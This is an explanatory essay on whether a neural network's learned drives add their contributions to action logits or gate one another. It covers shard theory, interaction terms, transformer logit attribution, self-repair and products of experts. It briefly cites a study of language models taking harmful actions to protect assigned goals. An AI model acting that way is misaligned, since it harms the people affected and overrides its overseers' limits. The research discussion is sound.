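# Do learned drives add or gate one another? Additive and nonlinear models of how a network's motivations combine

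## What does it mean for learned drives to add or to gate one another?

A learned drive is a part of a neural network's computation that pushes behaviour toward some kind of outcome. It need not involve feeling or awareness. A network can learn several drives that favour different actions in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, for example, training strengthens the computations that came before a reward, so different rewards, or different routes to the same reward, can strengthen different computations.

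When two drives favour different actions, the network still produces only one, so their influences have to combine somewhere. On the additive model, each action's score is the sum of the drives' contributions. On the gating model, an active drive can increase, reduce or eliminate another drive's contribution.

Suppose an agent moving through a maze comes to a fork. The left passage leads to cheese, which earned the agent rewards in training. The right passage leads to a corner where the agent usually found its reward. One drive pushes toward cheese when the agent's input shows cheese, and another pushes toward the corner when the input shows an open route to it. Researchers have trained a similar network, though *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that its goals were richer than "get cheese" plus "go to the top-right". The fork with exactly two drives is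 an idealisation that keeps the arithmetic short.

### Logits, softmax and log-odds

A policy network, meaning a network that chooses an agent's actions, ends by giving each available action a number called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(a|x) = exp z(a|x) / Σ_b exp z(b|x)

Here x is the network's input, a is an action, z(a|x) is that action's logit, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions. Every action has the same denominator, so it cancels when one action's probability is divided by another's. That leaves

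log [ p(left|x) / p(right|x) ] = z(left|x) − z(right|x)

The left-hand side of the equation is the log-odds of turning left. Some systems first divide the logits by a "temperature", and the equation holds when the temperature is one. At a fork with two exits, the log-odds of turning toward the cheese determine the probability of taking each exit. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of turning toward the cheese, +2 means 88%, and −3 means about 5%.

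A push of +2 in log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but its effect on the probability depends on where the agent started. It adds 38 percentage points from log-odds of 0, but only 22 from −3. Whether two drives "add" therefore depends on the scale used to measure their effects.

### Shards and their bids

Much of the discussion of competing drives in trained networks uses vocabulary from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 to explain how human values form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes values as "shards", influences on decision-making that reinforcement events build up and particular contexts activate. For example, when someone tells a joke and sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry activates, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to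 tell the joke, become stronger in similar situations later.

Pope and Turner use "bidding" to describe how active shards shape a plan. In their example, a baby's past experience of juice has built a juice-shard. When that shard activates, it fires in a way that would historically have raised the probability of plans that ended in juice. Bidding consists only of this firing. There is no auction, and the shard need not represent other shards' bids.

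Shabadi and Mallik (2026) build a literal auction in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*. Each objective has its own policy, the policies bid according to how urgent the current state is, and the highest bidder takes control. If the cheese policy bid 2 and the corner policy bid 3 at the fork, the corner policy would choose the turn every time. If the same numbers were instead opposing contributions to the logits, the agent would still go for the cheese 27% of the time. The word "bid" covers both cases, so it doesn't specify how the drives combine.

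Turner has also given a version closer to how a network computes. In it, an agent always starts on the left of its maze, and a red exit is somewhere in the right half. Training might produce a "going right" component, which raises the logits of actions that lead right, and a "go to red thing" component. The agent competently goes right when nothing red is in view and goes to the red thing when there is one. Both components act on the logits, which suggests that their effects add. But the example doesn't settle what happens when the red thing is on the left, where adding and gating could lead to different behavior.

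*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an overview written in a research training programme, contains the plainest statement of the additive view. It describes the claim that shards are largely independent and do not interfere with each other. Under this claim, each activated shard runs in full and produces large log probabilities for the actions it favours, and the last layer adds these up and applies softmax. Adding log probabilities and applying softmax multiplies the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. If the cheese drive alone would give odds of 7.4 to 1 for turning left and the corner drive alone would give odds of 1 to 20, together they give odds of about 0.37 to 1.

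The overview's author neither agrees nor disagrees with this claim, and recommends looking inside policy networks to find out. LawrenceC, whose summary of shard theory is mentioned in the comments on the post, found no specific claims in the theory about the form of the bids, the weight of each shard, or how bids produce an action. This reading seems fairer, since an additive account and a gated account would fit shard theory equally well.

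Testing whether shards add or gate one another first requires identifying them in a network, and there is no agreed procedure for doing so. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* proposes collecting the parameter updates that reinforcement learning makes, training a second network to break them into a small number of recurring directions, and calling each direction a shard. The post suggests that readers try this and reports no results. Until a method like this works, "the drives" in any model are whatever parts an experimenter has decided to treat separately, and a network might not divide cleanly into such parts.

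The general picture has nevertheless lasted. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion from March 2026, one contributor thought shard theory described current language models' decision-making fairly well but expected it to fail for more intelligent and reflective systems. In the behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, an AI's decisions likewise come from a combination of "cognitive patterns" that gain and lose influence through selection. It is again an open question what "combination" means.

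### Three kinds of sum

We can write the alternatives precisely as three formulas. Let uᵢ(a) be how much drive i favours action a at this fork, and let cᵢ be 1 when the cue that triggers drive i is present and 0 when it is absent.

In a **fixed-weight sum** each drive has a constant weight wᵢ:

z(a|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(a)

In an **own-gated sum** a drive's weight depends on its own cue and on nothing that triggers the others:

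z(a|x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(cᵢ) uᵢ(a)

In a **cross-gated sum** the weight depends on the other drives' cues as well:

z(a|x) = Σᵢ gᵢ(c₁, …, cₙ) uᵢ(a)

The last formula also covers a weight that depends on the other drives' activity, as long as that activity is a function of the cues.

Taken literally, the fixed-weight sum can't describe the agent at the fork, because it would push toward the left passage just as hard with no cheese in the maze. Shard theory also excludes it, since shards by definition activate in some contexts and not in others. That leaves own-gating and cross-gating. Own-gating already involves a gate, since the cheese drive switches on and off, but the model is still additive because the corner cue doesn't affect that switching.

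A quantity called the interaction separates the two. Write z(1,1) for the log-odds of turning toward the cheese when both cues are present, z(1,0) when only the cheese cue is present, z(0,1) when only the corner cue is, and z(0,0) when neither is. Then

interaction = z(1,1) − z(1,0) − z(0,1) + z(0,0)

This is what remains of the joint effect of the two cues after subtracting their separate effects. It is always zero in an own-gated sum but can be nonzero in a cross-gated sum. In an own-gated sum, the cheese drive contributes the same amount to z(1,1) as to z(1,0), and the same amount to z(0,1) as to z(0,0), so its contributions cancel. The corner drive's contributions cancel in the same way.

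Suppose the log-odds at the fork are 0 with no cue, +2 with the cheese cue alone, and −3 with the corner cue alone. In one agent, the two drives add. In another, the corner cue also halves the cheese drive's contribution, from 2 to 1.

| Cues present | Log-odds, drives add | Chance of cheese | Log-odds, corner cue halves cheese term | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
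| Cheese only | +2 | 88% | +2 | 88% |
| Corner only | −3 | 5% | −3 | 5% |
| Both | −1 | 27% | −2 | 12% |

In the first agent the interaction is −1 − 2 + 3 + 0 = 0. In the second it is −2 − 2 + 3 + 0 = −1. The same thing shows up if we write the second agent's log-odds as a formula in the two cues:

z = 2c₁(1 − ½c₂) − 3c₂ = 2c₁ − 3c₂ − c₁c₂

The gate has produced a term in which the cues multiply, and the coefficient of that term is the interaction.

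The first three rows are identical for the two agents, so testing one cue at a time can't tell them apart. The fourth row shows that the drives combine in some way other than own-gated addition, but it doesn't show how. An agent in which the cheese cue strengthened the corner drive, from −3 to −4, would also give −2.

Whether two drives appear to interact also depends on the scale. If we compute the interaction for the purely additive agent from its probabilities instead of its log-odds, we get 0.27 − 0.88 − 0.05 + 0.50 = −0.16, even though no drive in that agent gates another. The apparent interaction comes from softmax, which squeezes probabilities near 0 and 1. A claim that two drives "interact" therefore needs to specify a scale. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) does this in its additive hypothesis for language models that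 must weigh an assigned goal against a harm. The hypothesis is that a given goal shifts the log-odds of the model's choice by the same amount whichever harm stands against it.

### Do bids add or multiply?

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, a forum post that tries to attach numbers to shard theory, shows how much turns on the scale. It imagines an agent with two shards. "Fatman" bids for actions that lead to doughnuts and "Littleboy" bids for actions that lead to being thin. Each has a certain bidding power in each context:

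| Context | Fatman | Littleboy |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in an adjacent room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

When there is one doughnut in the room and another next door, the post allows Fatman either 10 + 5 = 15 bids, if contexts add, or 10 × 5 = 50, if they multiply. It leaves the choice between them to experiment. It also suggests that repetition probably counts for less each time. A second doughnut in the same room would then add less than the first, and a doughnut next door may be worth less than 5 once there is one within reach.

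All of this concerns how one shard's power varies with its own triggers. Cross-gating here would mean that a mirror could reduce what a doughnut is worth to Fatman, and neither rule determines whether it could.

We can't answer even the narrower question without knowing how bids become actions, which the post doesn't specify. Suppose the agent picks between the two shards' favoured actions in proportion to their bids. In the unremarkable room, the log-odds of the doughnut action are then 0. A doughnut in the room raises them to log 10, or 2.3, and a doughnut next door raises them to log 5, or 1.6. With both doughnuts present and bids that multiply, Fatman has 50 bids to Littleboy's 1, and the log-odds are 3.9. This equals 2.3 + 1.6, so the interaction is zero. With bids that add, Fatman has 15 to Littleboy's 2, so the log-odds are 2.0 and the interaction is −1.9. Under this rule, multiplying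 bids gives an additive model in log-odds. If the bids were instead contributions to the logits, adding them would give the additive model, and multiplying them would produce an interaction.

In the discussion under the post, its author describes what would count against such a model. A researcher would first propose some shards for a real maze agent, such as one for cheese and one for the upper-right corner, and the contexts that activate them. The model fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts the agent's behaviour, or if the only function that does is about as long as a list of the agent's move in every situation. The second condition is the important one for gating, because a weight that can depend on everything in the context can fit any behaviour.

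### What more than a weighted sum could mean

For any single input, a cross-gated sum is still a weighted sum, because the input fixes the weights. Softmax then converts the totals into probabilities. Someone who says that drives do more than add might mean only that the weights depend on other drives, as when the corner cue halves the cheese term. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up to the maze work, reports that "spatial gating" selects among several targets, which may be a mechanism of this kind.

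A stronger claim is that the combination depends on history. Suppose the agent reaches the same fork twice and sees the same cues, once after ten steps toward the cheese and once after ten steps toward the corner. If it tends to keep heading in the direction it was going, no function of the present cues, additive or gated, can give the right log-odds both times. The network would need memory or an input that includes its own past. If the input includes the past, we can count that past as another cue and write a cross-gated sum again, so the claim is meaningful only for a stated list of cues.

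In the most demanding sense, drives respond to how the others might respond. Udell and Noosphere89, in a reference entry on shard theory, allow that shards in large networks could be sophisticated enough for negotiation games to model them well. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* raises the possibility that shards have access to each other's plans and even to commitment devices, though it doubts that present reinforcement-learning agents are advanced enough for the latter. At the fork, the cheese drive would push less hard now because the corner drive would otherwise push harder at the next junction. Unlike ordinary gating, which depends on what the other drive is doing, this kind of bargaining would depend on what the other drive would do in a situation that may never arise. Changing the corner drive's behaviour at the next junction could therefore alter the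 agent's turn at the fork, even if the agent never reaches that junction.

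## Do the contributions inside a transformer simply sum?

In the simplest additive model, the last layer of a network adds up what each drive contributes. This is almost literally true of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Nearly every component affects the output by adding a vector to a running total, and the network computes the logits from that total. But the vector a component adds can depend on anything in the input, so one drive can gate another even when the contributions sum exactly.

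### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which then passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Every head and MLP computes a new vector from the stream and adds it back in. No component can overwrite the stream, so a later component can remove something only by adding its negative.

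This way of describing transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The usual formula for an attention layer stacks its heads' results into one long vector and multiplies that by one large matrix. The paper points out that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the products. Heads in the same layer therefore work in parallel, without using one another's results.

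Elhage and colleagues then analysed a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Multiplying out its matrices turns the logits into a sum over paths from input to output. One path runs straight from the current token to the logits and can only capture which tokens tend to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other path runs through one head, which adjusts the logits according to earlier tokens. Even in this small model, the weights in the sum aren't constant, because each head's term is weighted by how strongly the head attends to each token, which depends on the text.

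### Splitting a logit into contributions

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at the final token and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token the model could produce. A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised stream and that token's vector. In an agent, actions take the place of tokens.

Write hᵢ(x) for the vector that component i adds on input x, counting the embedding as a component, so that the final stream is r(x) = Σᵢ hᵢ(x). Let vₐ be the unembedding vector for action a, and let s(x) be the number by which the normalisation divides the stream. Then

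z(a|x) = vₐ · r(x) / s(x) = Σᵢ vₐ · hᵢ(x) / s(x)

The second step uses only the fact that multiplying a sum by a vector gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding. Interpretability researchers call this split direct logit attribution. Each term is one component's direct contribution, and a drive that consists of several components contributes the sum of their terms. Subtracting one action's logit from another's splits the log-odds in the same way:

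log [ p(left|x) / p(right|x) ] = Σᵢ (v_left − v_right) · hᵢ(x) / s(x)

These equations are exact if s(x) is the value the network actually computed and any constant bias counts as one more term. They hold for every input and every transformer of this design, so they can't show whether drives gate one another. In the agent whose corner cue halves the cheese drive's contribution, attribution with both cues present gives +1 for the cheese drive and −3 for the corner drive, which correctly add to −2. The halving happened earlier, when the network computed hᵢ(x). To detect it, we would have to compare the +1 with the +2 that the cheese drive contributes when the corner cue is absent.

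### A divisor that every contribution shares

The scale s(x) measures the size of the whole stream, so it depends on every contribution. In RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, s(x) is the square root of the average squared entry. LayerNorm, an older form, first subtracts the average entry from each entry.

Suppose one drive writes a vector of length 3 along an action's direction, and the stream contains nothing else. Scaling the stream to length 1 leaves a component of 1 along that direction. (RMSNorm divides by a constant multiple of the length.) A second drive then writes a vector of length 4 at right angles to the first. It adds nothing to the action's logit directly, but it increases the stream's length to √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the component along the action's direction falls to 3/5 = 0.6. If this component is the log-odds of taking the action, the probability drops from 73% to 65%.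 If each drive has its own cue and the log-odds are 0 with neither cue, the interaction is the log-odds with both cues, minus the log-odds with each cue alone, plus the log-odds with neither, or 0.6 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −0.4.

This is cross-gating by the previous section's definition, but a limited kind. The divisor is the same for every action, so it works like the softmax temperature. It can widen or narrow the gap between two actions' logits but, biases aside, it can't change which is higher. In a realistic stream, a single write changes the divisor very little. If the stream already held a vector of length 20 at right angles to both writes, the second write would reduce the first drive's contribution by only about 2%.

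Still, 2% of a large total can be as big as one component's whole contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, wrote the effect of removing an attention head, with all later components held fixed, as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

where S is the scale before the removal and S′ the scale after it. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it shrinks the stream so that S/S′ = 1.02. Losing the head costs 0.51, but the rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit, which falls by only 0.21.

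Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how closely each head's attributed contribution matches its true effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. To find the true effect, they subtracted the head's vector from the final stream, normalised again, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. On average, the attributed contribution differed from the true effect by 49% of the true effect's typical size. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 models of four sizes while replacing the scale used in normalisation with a fixed number, one normalisation step at a time. The discrepancy was zero in the resulting version of GPT-2 Small.

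Without the shared divisor, these models had a prediction loss on filtered test text less than 0.1 above that of the best comparison model, although the largest of them failed badly on a few unfiltered sequences. So GPT-2 models can do nearly as well without the divisor, even though it can badly distort an estimate of what one head does.

### Direct and total effects

Attribution measures what a component added to the logits. It doesn't show what the logits would have been without that component, because later components compute their own vectors from a stream that includes the earlier ones. A component's direct effect is the change in the output when its vector changes and every other component's vector stays the same. Its total effect also includes the effects of the resulting changes in later components' vectors.

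Rushing and Nanda give an example in which a later component cancels 70% of what an earlier one writes. Suppose a head in the cheese drive adds 2 to the log-odds at the fork, and a later feed-forward layer responds by subtracting 1.4. Attribution correctly lists +2 and −1.4. But if a researcher deletes the head, the −1.4 disappears too, and the log-odds fall by only 0.6.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two kinds of effect in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, they measured every layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer. Then they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the later layers respond. For most layers, the total damage was smaller than the loss of the direct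 contribution alone. They had expected it to be at least as large, since later layers would be missing something they normally use.

There were two reasons. After the ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. They were also roughly proportional to the loss. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response.

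Such compensation is now usually called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda looked for it more widely, in several families of models. They replaced one attention head at a time on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for most models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

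Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose when the head was removed. The change in normalisation scale offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough. Small sets of neurons that normally opposed the head also opposed it less. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. These neurons differed between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

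### Does self-repair make drives interact?

Self-repair shows that components aren't causally independent, but this alone doesn't make two drives interact. In the earlier example, a feed-forward layer cancels 70% of the cheese head's write of +2. If the corner drive contributes −3, the log-odds are +0.6 with the cheese cue alone, −3 with the corner cue alone, and 2 − 1.4 − 3 = −2.4 with both. The interaction is −2.4 − 0.6 + 3 = 0, because the layer weakens the cheese drive by the same amount whether or not the corner cue is present. If the layer cancelled the cheese head's write only when the corner cue was present, the interaction would be −2.4 − 2 + 3 = −1.4.

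We therefore need to know how the later component's response depends on the rest of the input, and deleting a component entirely gives only one point on that curve. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured more points in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the asserted fact, and asked whether each was true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to a series of values between those for the true and false statements, and at each value measured how much various later parts of the network supported or opposed the correct verdict.

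Most of the responses were close to straight lines, whereas a backup that stays idle until the signal disappears would give a flat line followed by a jump. Of 81 later directions (single neurons or similarly small units), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The contribution rose as the signal fell in 52 of these and fell along with the signal in the other 16. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the responses at two others fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposing units were already at work in the intact network and that weakening the signal only releases their opposition.

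This makes self-repair look more compatible with an additive model than the word "repair" suggests, at least for this task and within the signal's normal range. Beyond that range, the responses levelled off. The effects were also not additive in models with two such neurons, where changing both by a small amount moved the later units by more than the sum of the separate changes.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with one from unrelated text, which usually shrinks the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues moved a neuron between two values that it takes naturally, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream.

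Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, provide the most complete accounting so far. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Some attention heads retrieve the right name and raise its logit. Others, called copy-suppression heads, lower the logit of a name that the model is about to copy. When the researchers disabled retrieval heads, they could write the damage to the log-odds of "Mary" over "John" as

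fall in log-odds = contribution removed − suppression released − net change in other components − change due to normalisation

In GPT-2 XL, disabling the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Of that, 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from other components, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. They removed a similar contribution from each, then repeated the experiment while holding the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their original outputs. If later components made no difference, the log-odds would fall by exactly the contribution removed.

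| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in log-odds, later heads free | Fall in log-odds, selected heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the log-odds rose after the damage. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about two-thirds of the loss reached the output. One reason is that the smallest model's copy-suppression heads were subtracting about 1.1 logits before the damage, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so there was more suppression to release.

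In the 410M, 1B and 6.9B models, holding the selected heads fixed brought the fall close to the contribution removed. In the 2.8B model, the fall was twice the contribution removed, so the responses of components that were not held fixed must have added to it. The sum of direct contributions therefore poorly predicts the effect of removing a component, and the size of the error depends on the model. These results come from one narrow task with templated sentences.

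### Additive recall of facts

The best-known argument that language models work by addition concerns the recall of facts. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They call a mechanism additive if it meets three criteria:

- Several components each make an independent, direct and positive contribution to the correct answer's logit.
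- Those components differ in which other answers they favour.
- Their contributions reinforce one another on the correct answer, even if some of the components alone would rank another answer first.

Chughtai and colleagues found four sources of such contributions. "Subject heads" attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. "Relation heads" attend to "country of" and raise the logits of many countries. "Mixed heads" do both, and the researchers could separate the two contributions because a head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to. The feed-forward layers mostly raise the logits of many answers of the right type. Italy ends up with the highest logit because it is both a country and associated with the Colosseum.

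These criteria are weaker than the own-gated sum of the previous section, because a network could meet all three while one cue controlled the size of another component's contribution. More telling evidence against gating is that some subject heads "misfire". When a prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still raises the logit of "basketball". Other contributions outweigh that head's, but the question about countries doesn't switch it off, as a gate would. Similarly, the relation heads' contributions hardly varied with the subject, and replacing their outputs with those from other prompts didn't reduce performance on average.

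The separation wasn't perfect. Some subject heads depended indirectly on the relation, because it affected where they attended, and preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The dataset was also small and handwritten. All of these components help to produce one correct answer, whereas the drives at the fork favour different actions.

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate addition with a network that classifies whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit could add 1 to the "true" logit for numbers divisible by 2, another could add 1 for numbers divisible by 3, and a constant could add 1.5 to the "false" logit. The log-odds of "true" are then +0.5 if the number is divisible by both 2 and 3, −0.5 if it is divisible by only one of them, and −1.5 if it is divisible by neither. The interaction between the two conditions is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 −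 1.5 = 0, even though the network favours "true" only when both hold. An agent that acts only when two cues are both present may likewise just be adding their effects and comparing the total with a threshold.

They conjecture that models are generally more likely to learn additive solutions than non-additive ones. Combining several shallow circuits takes fewer successive steps than building one deep circuit, so it may be easier to learn. Small contributions to wrong answers also do little harm, because softmax gives almost all the probability to an answer whose logit is well ahead. Earlier work on toy models gives the conjecture some support, but the experiments on factual recall don't test it, since they cover one kind of task and don't compare additive with non-additive solutions during training.

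Later work has found that layers often partly cancel each other's contributions rather than reinforce them. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the vectors that different layers add, averaging over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, layers through much of the network tended to partly reverse the vector added by the layer just before. The average cosine similarity between the vectors from neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern.

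No component was deleted in these runs, so deletion can't explain the pattern. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's vector up or down, the next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion, but that layer fully reversed some parts of the vector and strengthened others. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. This would be a form of gating, but they didn't test the idea.

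Vaidyanathan and others, cited by Ahmad and colleagues, found more direct evidence of interaction. On the same task of choosing between two names, the effects of swapping activations between prompts contained interaction terms, which grew linearly with the size of the swap.

### Transformers that no longer use a plain sum

Some recent models change how the contributions are summed. A standard transformer adds every component's output to the stream with a weight of one (*Delta Attention Residuals*, 2026). The total grows with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks, which *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes as dilution. In Attention Residuals, introduced by the team behind the Kimi language models, each layer instead reads a weighted average of the earlier outputs. In the formula given in *Depth Memory* (2026), the layer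 computes a score for each earlier output from that output's content, and a softmax converts the scores into weights.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses a version of this method. The model groups its layers into blocks of eight, sums the outputs within each block as usual, and applies the softmax weights to the block totals.

Because softmax weights must sum to one, the weight on each earlier output depends on the scores of all the others. If two earlier outputs have equal scores, each gets a weight of 1/2. If the second one's score rises by 1.1, the weights become about 1/4 and 3/4. The first output then contributes about half as much to the next layer's input, even though it hasn't changed.

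## What would a sum of drives look like from outside, and how would gating differ?

Adding logits can produce compromises, vetoes, or one drive that consistently wins, so an agent that shows any of these may have no gates. With gating, the amount by which one drive shifts the log-odds changes when another drive's cue appears. Detecting this requires measuring the shift in log-odds both with and without the other cue.

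### Compromise

Suppose an agent can choose among three actions. One drive adds 3, 2 and −2 to their logits, and another adds −2, 2 and 3. The totals are 1, 4 and 1, so the agent usually takes the second action, even though neither drive favours it most.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drive alone | 73% | 27% | 0.5% |
| Other drive alone | 0.5% | 27% | 73% |
| Logits added | 4.5% | 91% | 4.5% |
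| Probabilities averaged | 37% | 27% | 37% |

This happens because exponentials turn addition into multiplication. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that softmax would give for each drive alone, then

p(a) = p₁(a) p₂(a) / Σ_b p₁(b) p₂(b)

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, calls a model of this form a product of experts and uses it for data such as images, where each expert captures one regularity. An expert can put much of its probability in the wrong place as long as the other experts put little there. In the table, one drive gives action 1 a probability of 73%, but the other gives it 0.5%, so the product is tiny. Both drives give action 2 a moderate 27%, so its combined probability is 91% after the products are rescaled to sum to 1.

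The sum and the product are therefore the same model on two scales. Luce and Narens (1983) make a similar point about classical physics, where taking logarithms turns a product of two attributes into a sum, and they call the two representations equally satisfactory.

Averaging the probabilities instead gives what Hinton calls a mixture. It describes an agent that picks one drive at random and acts on that drive alone. An average can't exceed the larger of the two probabilities, so action 2 stays at 27%. Over many trials, this agent would mostly take one of the two extreme actions, while the additive agent would take the middle action nine times out of ten.

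The additive agent is also much more confident in action 2 than either drive alone would make it. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats such sharpening in language models as excess confidence that the components don't justify. The size of the excess depends on how one divides the model into components. Whether or not that confidence is justified, drives can produce a confident compromise without responding to each other.

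### Vetoes

A product is small if any of its factors is close to zero, so a single drive can veto an action. Suppose one drive gives three actions logits of 3, 2 and −2, and a second drive adds −10, 0 and 0. The probability of action 1 falls from 73% to about 0.01%, and that of action 2 rises to 98%. The odds of action 2 against action 3 remain 55 to 1, because the second drive adds the same amount to both logits.

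From outside, a veto is hard to distinguish from a gate that silences the other drive. In one version of the fork, the cheese drive contributes +5 to the log-odds of turning toward the cheese and the corner drive contributes −10. When both cues are present, the agent turns toward the cheese 0.7% of the time if the two drives add, and 0.005% of the time if the corner cue completely silences the cheese drive. In a hundred trials, even the additive agent would turn toward the cheese less than once on average.

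The logits easily separate the two agents, at −5 and −10. A stronger cheese cue would also separate them. If the cheese drive contributed +12, it would outweigh the additive agent's veto, raising the log-odds to +2, and the agent would turn toward the cheese 88% of the time. In the gated agent, the silenced cheese drive would still contribute nothing.

### One winner without a gate

An agent can also act on one drive almost every time without any competition inside it if its softmax temperature is low, because a low temperature magnifies the differences between logits. With total logits of 1, 4 and 1 for three actions, the agent takes the middle action 91% of the time at temperature 1 and 99.5% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of taking the action with the highest logit approaches 100%.

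A low temperature can produce the same behavior as a gate in one condition. With both cues present, the additive agent from the original fork has log-odds of −1. At temperature 0.5 these become −2, and the agent turns toward the cheese 12% of the time, as often as the agent whose corner cue halves the cheese drive. The two agents differ when only one cue is present. With the cheese cue alone, the low-temperature agent has log-odds of +4 instead of +2, and with the corner cue alone it has −6 instead of −3. Its interaction is −2 − 4 + 6 + 0 = 0. Changing the temperature multiplies every log-odds by the same number, so it can't create an interaction, though it can magnify an existing one.

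Temperature still matters for anyone who works backwards from sampled choices to logits. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* samples the language model's choices at a temperature of 0.7. At that temperature, a logit difference of 2 between two options gives the favored one a probability of about 95%. Someone who assumed a temperature of 1 would infer a difference of about 2.9 from the same probability.

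Always taking the top-scoring action hides more, because the agent's choices show only the sign of the total. With both cues present, agents with log-odds of −1 and −2 both turn toward the corner every time. A researcher could tell them apart by strengthening the cheese cue. The choice would flip when the cheese drive's normal contribution passed 3 in the additive agent and 6 in the agent that halves it, and it would never flip if the corner cue silenced the drive. This test works only if the researcher has measured the drive's normal contribution separately, because an ungated cheese drive that levels off at 2.9 would also never flip the choice.

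### Interactions that a change of scale removes

At the original fork, the additive agent has an interaction of zero in log-odds but −0.16 in probability, so the corner cue seems to weaken the cheese drive on the probability scale. In relative terms, the corner cue seems to strengthen the cheese drive, because the cheese cue multiplies the chance by 1.8 without the corner cue and by 5.7 with it.

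Rohrer and Arslan (2021) show how much such readings can differ, using a simulated company that offers some of its staff mentoring. Among people working on site, mentoring cut the chance of quitting from 46.0% to 32.1%. Among remote workers, it cut the chance from 4.5% to 1.1%. The effect was larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger among remote workers in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59). Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the question. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at percentage points. Likewise, someone who wants to know how often an agent will take the cheese should look at probabilities. To find out whether one drive gates another, we need the scale on which the network adds their contributions.

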